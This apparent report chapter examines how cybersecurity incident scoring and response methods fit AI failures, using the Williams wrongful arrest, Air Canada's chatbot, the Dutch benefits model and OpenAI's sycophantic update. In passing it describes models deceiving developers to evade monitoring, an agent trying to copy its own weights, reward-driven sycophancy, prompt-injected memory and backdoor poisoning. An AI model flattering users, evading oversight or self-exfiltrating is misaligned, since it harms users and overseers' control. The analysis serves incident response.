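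The reporting agency supplies the first four. CISA's analysts judge the last three and infer the observed activity from the attack vector, if it is known.

The OSCE, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes the calculation in its report on how member states classify cyber incidents. Each possible answer has a score and each input has a weight, and the result is a weighted arithmetic mean between 0 and 100:

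score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

Here *s* is the score of the answer chosen for an input, and *w* is the weight of that input.

CISA's guidelines give no weights. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo*, an online calculator, lets visitors set their own but describes its settings as "notional" and different from the ones the government uses. An outsider can therefore follow the method but can't reproduce an official score.

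The score determines a priority level. The guidelines define the levels in words and don't say what range of scores belongs to each:

- **Emergency (black)**: an imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or the lives of Americans.
- **Severe (red)**: likely to have a significant impact on civil liberties, foreign relations, public health, public safety, or the country's military or economic security.
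- **High (orange)**: likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of those, or on public confidence.
- **Medium (yellow)**: may have an impact on them.
- **Low (green)**: unlikely to have one.
- **Baseline, minor (blue)**: highly unlikely to have one.
- **Baseline, negligible (white)**: unsubstantiated or inconsequential.

If an incident's severity level reaches "high", CISA suggests that the agency declare it a major incident. The agency must report a major incident to Congress within seven days.

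The guidelines date from April 2017, and CISA still presents their scoring system as its working method. They take their attack vectors and impact factors from the 2012 NIST edition. NIST withdrew that edition in 2025, but federal reporting still uses its categories.

### A hospital and a wrongful arrest

Two cases show how the scoring works. The first is a hypothetical but typical ransomware attack. Criminals lock a hospital's patient records and the computers that run its laboratory machines, and they copy some of the records. The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere, needs outside help to recover, and can't tell how long recovery will take.

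The second case is real, and Kashmir Hill (2020) reported it for *The New York Times* in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a still from the shop's security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, who was not the thief. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him outside his house, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The city settled with him for $300,000 in 2024.

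People made several of the mistakes in this case. The detectives relied on the match even though it came with a written warning that it was only an investigative lead. But without the false match, they would have had no reason to show the contractor Williams's photograph.

On the 2012 levels, the hospital rates "high" for functional impact because it can't provide some critical services to anyone. Its information impact is a privacy breach and arguably also an integrity loss, since the criminals altered the files by encrypting them. Its recoverability is "extended". The arrest rates "none" for functional impact, "none" for information impact and "regular" for recoverability, because Detroit's police could still provide all their services, nobody stole or altered a file, and no computer needed repair. The false match doesn't count as an integrity loss because that level is for information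 that somebody changed or deleted, and Williams's photograph was unchanged.

NIST SP 800-61 has a "not recoverable" level for incidents that nobody can undo, such as the publication of sensitive data. Williams's arrest and night in a cell can't be undone either, but the scale rates how well the organization can recover, and the person who had to recover was Williams, not the police department.

A CISA score needs some assumptions, because the real weights are secret:

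- All eight inputs have the same weight.
- The levels of each published scale lie at equal distances from 0 to 100, so the second of four levels scores 33. The observed activity has four stages.
- An input about an attacker scores 0 if there was no attacker.
- The hospital and the police department matter equally to the country. Both get 50 for cross-sector dependency and 75 for potential impact.
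- A criminal gang gets 50 for actor characterisation.

A security team may also deal with a phishing email during the day, so the table includes one. A gang sends it to a Detroit police officer, who reports it without opening the link.

| Input | Hospital ransomware | Wrongful arrest | Unopened phishing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | 100 (denial of critical services) | 0 | 0 |
| Information impact | 71 (data breach on a critical system) | 0 | 0 |
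| Recoverability | 67 (extended) | 0 (regular) | 0 (regular) |
| Location | 83 (critical systems) | 0 | 17 (business network) |
| Observed activity | 100 (effect) | 0 | 33 (engagement) |
| Actor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Cross-sector dependency | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Potential impact | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 596 | 125 | 225 |
| **Score (total ÷ 8)** | **about 75** | **about 16** | **about 28** |

The arrest scores zero on all six inputs that concern the event itself. Its 16 points come entirely from the importance of the Detroit police.

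The exact figures mean little, since different assumptions would change them. The order of the last two columns is more robust. The email had no effect and the arrest put an innocent man in jail, yet the email scores at least as high on every input and higher on three. It therefore ranks above the arrest under any weights that give at least one of those three inputs some weight.

There is a good defence of this result. On the narrow reading of NIST's definition, the arrest isn't a security incident, so nobody would submit it for scoring. A low score is also right for deciding whether to wake the computer security team, because they couldn't have got Williams released. The email might be the start of a break-in, which they know how to deal with.

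The defence is sound as long as another team is responsible for the arrest and has its own way of ranking it. If an organisation sends all its AI failures to the security team because no other team has both a ticketing system and someone on duty at night, the severity score determines how long each failure waits for a response.

### Public safety in the score

Someone could object that this is unfair to CISA, whose levels repeatedly refer to public health, public safety and civil liberties, and that the potential-impact input brings those concerns into the score.

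CISA defines potential impact as the overall national effect of "a total loss of service from the affected entity". This input is a fair guide to what is at stake in the hospital attack, because many people would suffer if the hospital closed, and the attack has already closed part of it. In the Detroit case, though, it measures the effect of the city having no police, so it would have the same value for the arrest, the phishing email and a lost laptop.

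Giving potential impact more weight doesn't help. If it counted double, the arrest's score would rise from 16 to 22 and the email's from 28 to 33, so the email would still rank higher. If only potential impact and cross-sector dependency counted, all three cases would score 62.5, and a closed hospital would rank no higher than an unopened link.

The wording of the levels is more promising than the inputs. Read literally, the definition of "high" covers a wrongful arrest, because it requires only that a demonstrable impact on civil liberties be likely. An analyst who ignored the arithmetic could therefore rate the arrest "high", although its score of 16 out of 100 is near the bottom of the scale. However, the definition probably refers to harm on a national scale, since the presidential directive behind the levels describes harm to the civil liberties, health and safety "of the American people".

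US-CERT recommends that organisations adapt the options and values to their own needs, so a police department could add a ninth input for harm to people outside the department. If the arrest got the full 100 on that input and the email got 0, both would score exactly 25 overall with equal weights. Even the maximum score for harm to a person would only raise the arrest to the same severity as the email with the unopened link, because the other eight inputs dilute it.

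CERT/CC, the computer security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, avoids that problem in its scheme for ranking software vulnerabilities. The harms covered by its safety levels include physical harm, environmental damage, financial loss and psychological harm. A vulnerability reaches a level if it meets any one of that level's conditions, so loss of life is enough for "critical", however mild the other effects. Security rankings can therefore account for public safety, but how the inputs are combined matters as much as which inputs are chosen.

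Even this scheme would miss most of what happened to Williams. It has no condition for loss of liberty, and the level below "critical" requires psychological harm to "populations of people". It also ranks flaws that somebody might exploit, whereas the harm to Williams had already happened.

### Scales that start from harm

The organisations that define AI incidents by harm have set their own thresholds for serious cases, and two of those thresholds are in legislation.

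| Scale | What counts as serious | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, serious AI incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Nobody; the OECD published it in 2024 as a common definition |
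| EU AI Act, serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| California SB 53, critical safety incident | Four kinds of event involving the most powerful models, set out below | Developers of those models, since 1 January 2026 |
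| MIT AI Incident Tracker | No single line; the tracker rates the severity of each incident | Nobody; it is a research tool |

The OECD and AI Act definitions are nearly identical, but a small difference between them matters for Williams. The OECD definition requires a violation of rights to be serious but doesn't explain how serious. Thirty hours in custody for somebody else's theft would surely qualify. The AI Act doesn't require the violation to be serious. Read literally, it classes any breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights as a serious incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to it, which puts a minor breach in the same class as a death.

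The Act sets different reporting deadlines for some incidents that its definition groups together. A provider normally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure.

None of this yet protects anyone in Williams's position in Europe. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, which include software that identifies people from their faces at a distance. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

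SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
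- a model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk here is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

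The Williams case falls well short of this threshold because police face-recognition software isn't a frontier model and nobody was physically hurt. Under the first item, the theft of a leading model's weights would become a critical safety incident only after somebody had died or been injured, even though it would be a grave breach of confidentiality under any NIST edition.

The harm scales have the opposite gap to CISA's. They exclude the hospital attack if no AI system played a part in it, however many patients suffered. That isn't a fault in a scale for AI, but it means that hospital staff who face a ransomware attack and a chatbot that gives wrong doses, as they may on the same morning, can't use one of these scales to decide which to handle first.

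Harm is also difficult to grade. The MIT tracker rates every incident, which is more informative than a single threshold. But in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study, experts' severity ratings agreed only weakly. It is much easier to agree on whether a hospital's laboratory is working. Replacing NIST's factors with a scale of human harm would make severity ratings more relevant but probably less consistent.

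### Many small harms

If Detroit's police had arrested a hundred people on false matches, the hundred arrests together would score 16 on the assumptions above, the same as a single arrest, because none of the eight inputs is the number of people affected. CISA collects the number of systems, records and users affected as a separate item in the report, but the people arrested would not count as users.

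Scoring several incidents together is already a problem in ordinary security. LIFARS (2018), a security company, observed that the scoring system didn't account for several compromises at once, so people would have to allow for this themselves. The OSCE notes that the American approach includes a judgement on whether incidents are connected and how to combine them when assessing a campaign. Connected attacks usually share an attacker, but connected AI failures may share only a model, and the organisations using it may not know of one another.

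AI also makes small harms faster to produce. Microsoft points out that a gap in a safety classifier, the filter that screens a model's answers, lets through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. A team that ranked each output separately would put them all at the bottom of the queue.

Adding up many small harms is straightforward when the harm is lost money. If a pricing model overcharges 50,000 tenants by $20 each, they have lost $1 million. It is less clear whether this is as serious as one family losing $1 million, since the tenants can all still pay for food. Insults, refusals and hours in custody have no common unit. The OECD lets a "series of events" count as one incident, which allows their harms to be added up, but it doesn't explain how. SB 53's thresholds apply to a single incident, so harm that builds up slowly falls outside its definition of catastrophic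 risk even if the total passes $1 billion.

### Probability and near misses

Most of CISA's levels rank incidents by how likely harm is. An incident is "low" if it is unlikely to affect public safety or the other interests, whether it would injure a few people or a few thousand. This loses information about rare but very large harms. For example, a fault with a 1 in 100 chance of causing 500 wrongful arrests will cause five on average. By that measure it is worse than one wrongful arrest that has certainly happened, even though CISA's scale would describe harm from the fault as "unlikely".

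A responder has good reason to consider probability, because only future harm is still preventable. Cichonski and colleagues tell handlers to consider both the effect of an incident so far and its likely effect if they don't contain it immediately. Williams's arrest was most urgent during the 30 hours when somebody could have released him. By the time a journalist wrote about it, it was no longer urgent but just as serious. A single number therefore can't be right for both the responder and the person who later compiles the statistics.

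Actual and possible harm can differ sharply in a near miss. A factory robot that a worker switches off in time harms nobody, but it could have killed someone. The OECD has a separate term, "serious AI hazard", for something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. The AI Act's definition excludes the robot case because it covers only events that led to harm. SB 53 mostly requires harm too, but its item on deceptive models doesn't, so a developer may have to report a model that evaded monitoring and hurt nobody.

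The US government has not yet chosen a scale for rating the severity of AI agent incidents. In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA write that the severity of a control incident may depend on what the agent did and on the degree of impact to "internal or external systems". They advise organisations to establish severity scoring for both control incidents and near misses, but list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work, so each developer has to invent its own scale. One developer might rate an agent's failed attempt to copy its own weights by the actual result, while another might rate it by what would have happened if the attempt had worked.

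## Detecting and investigating AI failures

Security teams expect to learn of incidents mainly from their own computers' logs, and the 2025 edition of SP 800-61 organises its advice on detection around those logs. But the logs of an AI failure may look normal, so the organisation may first hear of it from the person it harmed.

### From log entries to a declared incident

Nelson and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of networks, hardware, software, staff activity, buildings and outside service providers. The aim is to find unauthorised activity, deviations from expected activity and changes in the organisation's security. Computers keep logs of what they do and when.

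Suppose a thief has stolen the password of a hospital accountant. The hospital would find out in roughly these steps:

1. **Filter.** The hospital's systems log far more events than anyone could read, so software picks out a small number for people to look at. One is a login to the accountant's account from abroad at 3 a.m.
2. **Correlate.** The software connects that login with another server's record of a large download from the payroll system ten minutes later.
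3. **Compare.** The foreign address is on a list of addresses that criminals have used before. Security staff call such a known sign of a break-in an indicator of compromise.
4. **Declare.** An analyst checks the case against the hospital's criteria, allows for known false alarms, and declares an incident.

This works because a thief's login leaves a different trace from the accountant's, and because somebody has seen similar thefts before. Neither is true of many AI failures. Nelson and colleagues make some allowance for unusual technology by recommending regular manual log reviews wherever automatic monitoring isn't good enough. A hospital could review its chatbot's logs this way.

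### What to keep before anything goes wrong

Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, thinks the existing approach to incident response needs new contents more than a new design. In his abstract in *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for NIST's May 2026 workshop, he writes that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline". An organisation has to list its models, training data, searchable document stores and agents' tools, and start collecting the right logs before it needs them.

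The table applies this to the hospital chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose.

| What to keep | What it would tell an investigator | Nearest advice in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of models, data and tools | Which model answered, and which documents it could search | Automatically updated inventories of software, services and data |
| Prompts and outputs | What the patient asked and what the chatbot replied | Log records, available for continuous monitoring |
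| Model version, system prompt and settings | Whether a recent change caused the answer | Configuration management, and checks for departures from security baselines |
| A baseline of normal behaviour | How often the chatbot got doses wrong before | Monitoring for deviations from expected activity |

The guide has something relevant in every row, which supports Saul's view. But a hospital that followed it carefully might log the time and size of each chatbot request but not its text. In the same programme, James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, describes AI infrastructure as "often unlogged".

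Patients tell a chatbot private things, so a complete archive of prompts is another collection of medical data that somebody could steal. The hospital may also be unable to record everything in the table on its own. If it rents the model from another company, that company knows which version was running and whether anything changed that day. Nelson and colleagues address this in general terms by calling for supplier contracts that cover incident disclosure and information sharing. The hospital has to negotiate those terms before it signs, and a small customer may not have much influence.

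### Harmful answers that look normal

In the hospital's logs, the wrong dose would probably look like any other answer. The chatbot received a question, searched the permitted documents and replied within a second or two. No address matches a list of those used by known criminals, and no file has changed. The error is in the meaning of the reply, and software can detect it only by comparing the reply with a correct one.

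A correct answer for comparison is often missing, according to Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. This is NIST's report AI 800-4, which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation based on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds:

- **Functionality**: whether the system still works as intended.
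- **Operational**: whether the service stays up and runs consistently.
- **Human factors**: whether people get good-quality output and can understand the system.
- **Security**: whether the system is open to attack or misuse.
- **Compliance**: whether it meets laws and other rules.
- **Large-scale impacts**: whether its wider effects are good for people.

The wrong dose is a failure of functionality. A security team mostly watches for the fourth kind of problem and some of the second, so it could do its job perfectly and still miss the wrong dose.

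For functionality, Rao and colleagues report that practitioners lack agreed baselines, thresholds for deciding when a deviation matters, and reliable data on what the right answers were. Drift is particularly difficult because a model's performance can decline gradually as users' questions diverge from those it was trained on, and no single answer marks when it became unreliable. Saul warns that such "silent drift" may not set off conventional alerts.

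The report collects expert opinion. Its workshop quotations come from notes, and it doesn't measure how often monitoring misses a failure. It is still good evidence that the people doing this work don't have settled methods. One participant said it was unclear what anyone was supposed to do after finding an anomaly, which is what an incident response plan is meant to set out. Another did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

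### Failures that don't repeat

An investigator of ordinary software usually tries to reproduce the fault. If a certain file crashes a program, opening it again will often cause another crash. Rao and colleagues point out that AI systems can respond differently to the same input. A language model typically calculates how likely each next word is and then picks one partly by chance, so the hospital's investigator could type in the patient's exact question and get the right dose.

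That result proves very little. If a failure has probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure happens once in 100 answers, an investigator has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in ten attempts, 63 per cent in 100, and 95 per cent in about 300. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100,000 such questions a day would give about 1,000 wrong answers.

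The formula also assumes that the investigator is testing the same system. By the time a complaint arrives, the supplier may have updated the model, or somebody may have edited the system prompt or replaced a document the chatbot searches. An agent is even harder to test, because its next step depends on what its tools returned, and a web page or database may have changed since. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues in the workshop programme that an investigation fails without a "reproducibility envelope", which the organisation has to capture before the incident. That would mean saving the prompt, the output, the version, the settings and whatever the tools returned.

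Investigators don't always need to reproduce a failure. A stored copy of the conversation is enough to show that the chatbot gave the wrong dose, even if it never does so again. Reproducing a failure matters more for finding its cause, and can work well when the failure is frequent, as it did in xAI's experiments after Grok's July 2025 posts.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The first sign of a failure often comes from outside the organization, as it did at Air Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot on the site said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy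 did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

Nothing in the case suggests that an alert would have gone off. The chatbot replied promptly, and its answer included a working link to the page with the correct policy. Months of emails followed. On 5 February 2023, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. On 8 February, 89 days after the conversation, an employee admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

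To their credit, Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to set up ways for third parties to report possible incidents, and say staff should monitor these reports carefully and take them seriously. Air Canada's staff recognised the problem quickly once they had the screenshot.

The guide's examples of outside reports are a claim that one of the organisation's computers is attacking somebody, a user's complaint that a service is down, and a message from another response team. People who send such reports usually know they are reporting a technical problem. Moffatt wanted a refund, and such a request goes to customer service, where staff may see a fare dispute and never tell the people who run the chatbot. To catch such cases, an organisation has to teach its complaints staff to recognise an AI failure and give them a way to report it.

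Detection also can't rely on everybody complaining. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or if they don't know they can. A workshop participant added that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. That would bias a measure of customer satisfaction, but it matters less for detecting failures, which mainly requires hearing from unhappy users.

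The airline can't tell from one complaint how many other passengers received the same advice, but the guide's ordinary procedure applies well here. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to look for signs of an incident beyond the assets they already know about, because otherwise they may underestimate its size. Responders to a break-in would check other computers, and the airline would search old chatbot conversations for the same false promise, if it had kept them.

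In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. Moffatt had needed a screenshot as evidence and had waited more than a year for this small amount.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Moffatt could see that the chatbot and the airline's staff disagreed, but parents in the Netherlands who applied for childcare benefit had no such clue. In 2013, the tax authority there adopted a "risk classification model" to pick out applications that might be inaccurate or fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each applicant a risk score and used citizenship as one factor, with higher scores for applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The authority suspended payments to the parents the model selected, and officials then investigated them by hand without being able to see what had produced their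 scores.

Officials could label a parent a fraudster over something as small as a missing signature. Many parents had to pay back tens of thousands of euros. If they asked what they had done wrong, the authority often did not answer.

Nobody could have found the discrimination in a single file, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 Dutch citizens and 1,000 foreign citizens fill in their forms equally well, and the model selects 50 of the Dutch citizens and 100 of the foreign citizens. Each of the 150 files looks like a routine check. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the two selection rates, which requires records of the 1,850 people the model did not select as well as the 150 it did. Ordinary detection starts with filtering, and software that passes only suspicious cases to an analyst leaves out the unselected people needed for this comparison.

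Rao and colleagues identify the same gap in incident logs generally, which can miss harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in any one case. The problem in the Dutch case could have been found more easily, though, because citizenship was an explicit input. Anyone with a list of the model's inputs could have questioned it in 2013 without any statistics, so a good inventory would have been more useful than good monitoring. If a model instead used postcodes that in effect picked out the same people, an inventory wouldn't help, and only the comparison would reveal the problem.

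Four official advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could push people into serious financial trouble, years before the government acted on the warnings. The scandal became public in 2018, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in July 2020 on the use of nationality, and the cabinet fell in January 2021.

The number of people affected took even longer to establish. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), shows that 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who had applied were recognised as victims at the end of 2025. Recognised parents had received an average of about €40,400, and a document from the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026) puts the total at more than €1.7 billion.

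These figures cover the whole scandal, including harsh rules and ruthless debt collection that had nothing to do with software, so 43,753 is not the number of people an algorithm harmed. Amnesty International calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

### Looking for the root cause

Once the team knows what happened, it has to find out why. Nelson and colleagues recommend working out the sequence of events, then trying to determine which vulnerabilities, threats and threat actors were directly or indirectly involved. This is useful for the stolen password, where it shows that a criminal got in because the payroll system required only a password, but it explains much less about the two cases above.

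| Kind of cause | Example | What a search for vulnerabilities and attackers would find |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The Dutch model used citizenship as a risk factor | A design weakness, if the team thinks of discrimination as one |
| Objective | The tax authority had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of catching them | Nothing |
| Deployment context | A high score stopped a family's payments before anybody had checked the file | Nothing |
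| User reliance | Moffatt believed the chatbot and bought the tickets | Nothing |

The second row concerns the organisation's goal. Amnesty International says this goal gave the organisation a "perverse incentive" to take back as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were right. A perfectly accurate model would not have removed that incentive. The last row is not a user error either, because the Civil Resolution Tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable. It reasoned that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

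The guide's next recommendation answers this well. It is to analyse the incident for "the underlying or systemic root causes", with no mention of attackers, and all four rows fit that description. A team that followed all of the advice would therefore keep investigating after finding no attacker.

But the guide gives the team little help with this wider question. It lists kinds of vulnerability to look for, from software flaws to counterfeit hardware, but has no similar list of faulty goals or misplaced trust. The team may also lack the standing to ask. A security analyst can insist on a stronger login, but one who concluded that the tax authority's funding rule was causing false accusations would be criticising government policy, and would need support from senior managers to have any effect.

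### The Carnegie Mellon review

Outsiders who want to learn from a failure have even less information. At NIST's workshop in May 2026, Turri, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented a review comparing AI incident documentation with practice in aviation and cybersecurity. According to her abstract, the two main weaknesses are that records contain too little "phenotypical information" (descriptions of the system's observable characteristics) and that they depend on second-hand accounts of what went wrong.

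Aviation reports cover the whole course of a flight, from loading to disembarkation. Cybersecurity has standard identifiers, such as CVE numbers, and reporting requirements meant to produce first-hand, validated data. Turri gives several reasons why AI is harder to document. A system's behaviour depends closely on its data and on where people use it. Things can go wrong at many points in the system's life, including when somebody updates the data, retrains the model or responds to an earlier incident. It is also difficult to determine why a system did something from its visible behaviour.

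Some of the evidence may be several years old, because the talk has the same subject and almost the same subtitle as a 2023 paper by Turri and Dzombak, *Why We Need to Know More*. A poster with the same title compares the fields of three incident collections. The AI Incident Database already had fields for describing the system, so the main problem may be a lack of people who know the answers and are willing to give them. Participants in NIST's monitoring workshops likewise complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary.

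Determined outsiders can sometimes learn more. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, spent two years trying to obtain the training data, model file and code of a government system that scored people for risk. They made more than 100 freedom of information requests in a dozen countries, and built their investigation around a different Dutch system, in Rotterdam. They had good reason to ask for the training data. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams of experts tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. Success depended heavily on access to the training data, and the team without it failed.

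Better sources don't always reveal what caused a failure. The Air Canada decision is a primary document by an adjudicator who had read both sides' evidence, which makes it much stronger than a news report. But the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. An incident database editor can record exactly what the chatbot told Moffatt, but not whether a language model made up the refund rule or an employee had typed it into a script.

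## Containing, eradicating and recovering from AI failures

An organisation usually has to act before it knows why its AI system failed. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, warns that finding the cause can take weeks and recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deploying it. Staff would then know whether to switch the system off, restrict it or leave it running during the investigation.

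### The three steps and their AI counterparts

If a thief has stolen a hospital accountant's password, containment means blocking the account and disconnecting any computers the thief has reached, so that the incident can't spread. Eradication means deleting malware the thief left behind and fixing the weakness that let the thief in. Recovery means restoring the payroll records from a backup made before the break-in and confirming that the systems work.

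Nelson and colleagues tell the team to check the backup for signs of compromise before using it, check the restored system before putting it back online, and monitor it afterwards. These steps depend on a known good state, meaning a properly working copy from before the incident.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) lists AI measures for each step. The main ones all have a cost:

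| Measure | Step | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the feature | Containment | Harmful answers or actions stop at once | Everyone loses the feature, including people it served well |
| Narrow an agent's permissions | Containment | The agent can no longer delete, pay or send things without approval | The agent does less, and people spend time on approvals |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Containment | Known bad cases stop quickly | The filter misses new wordings and blocks some good answers |
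| Edit the system prompt | Containment | The model's behaviour can improve within hours | The fault stays in the model |
| Revert to an earlier model | Recovery, and eradication if the fault was new | The faulty model goes out of service | Users lose whatever the newer model did better |
| Retrain the model | Eradication | The fault may disappear from the model itself | This takes longest, costs most and can introduce new faults |

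The hospital whose chatbot recommended ten times the right dose could quickly filter out every answer that contains a dose, but that would also block correct doses. Switching the chatbot off is safer, though patients who relied on it at night would have to wait for a nurse.

Containment can destroy evidence. If staff clear an assistant's memory to stop it following a hidden instruction, they also erase the instruction. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore recommends copying the model's weights and the state of its document database first. Containment can also cause damage. Cichonski and colleagues warn that some malware wipes a computer's disk when the computer loses its connection. Similarly, stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's files could leave them in disorder.

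Under Microsoft's rough timetable, responders block known bad inputs and restrict access in the first hour, extend those measures to related cases within 24 hours, and fix the source over the following days or weeks. Microsoft considers lists of blocked words or requests useful in an emergency but hopeless as a permanent solution, because attackers find ways around them.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

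In April 2025, OpenAI contained, eradicated and recovered from a failure that involved no attacker. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, had made it sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as a model producing answers that raters will prefer but that are no better. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that ChatGPT reassured people even when they said they had stopped taking their medication.

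The cause lay in the training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

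OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results, and later called that the wrong decision.

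| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April | Released the update | |
| 26–27 April | Watched early use and user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong | Detection |
| Late on 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly | Containment |
| 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours | Recovery |
| Afterwards | Began changing its training, tests and release rules | Eradication and review |

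Reverting the model was both recovery and part of eradication, because it gave users a working version and took the faulty one out of service. The rest of the cause was in OpenAI's process, which could have produced another model with the same fault. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let personality or reliability problems block a release even when the numbers looked good, and give more weight to its testers' impressions. In the earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

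This is good evidence that NIST's procedure can work on failures that its definition of an incident leaves out. Raunak and Cihon class sycophancy as a malfunction, a category they separate from attacks on AI. Failures without an attacker are also common. Brennen cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, of which 95 per cent were unintentional. The sample ends before chatbots and cloned voices came into wide use, so the unintentional share is probably lower now.

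OpenAI had advantages that many organisations lack. It had built the model, it ran every copy on its own service, and it still had the old version. A hospital using the same model could have switched off its chatbot or changed its prompt, but would have had to wait for OpenAI to fix the model.

The evidence that the recovery worked comes mostly from OpenAI. Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Neither includes figures for how sycophantic the model was before, during or after the update. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the version it restored, though better than the update, may have had a milder form of the same fault.

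### Faults in a model's weights

Malware usually has files that responders can find and delete, but a behavior that a model has learned has no file of its own. It comes from the same weights that produce the model's useful answers.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in which use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company later traced the increase to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. The signal tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of those mentioning goblins.

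The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI attributes this to later training data that included some of the model's own answers mentioning goblins. In March 2026 the company withdrew the personality, and in training it removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing the creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model had the habit too. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the mentions of goblins. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

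OpenAI had removed the cause from its training process, but in a model it had already trained, it could only contain the fault with an instruction in the prompt. That was adequate for suppressing references to goblins, but it would be much less reassuring for dangerous medical advice, which could return whenever the instruction failed.

### How few documents can poison a model

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model, which is harder to notice than the goblins were because the behaviour appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents this takes.

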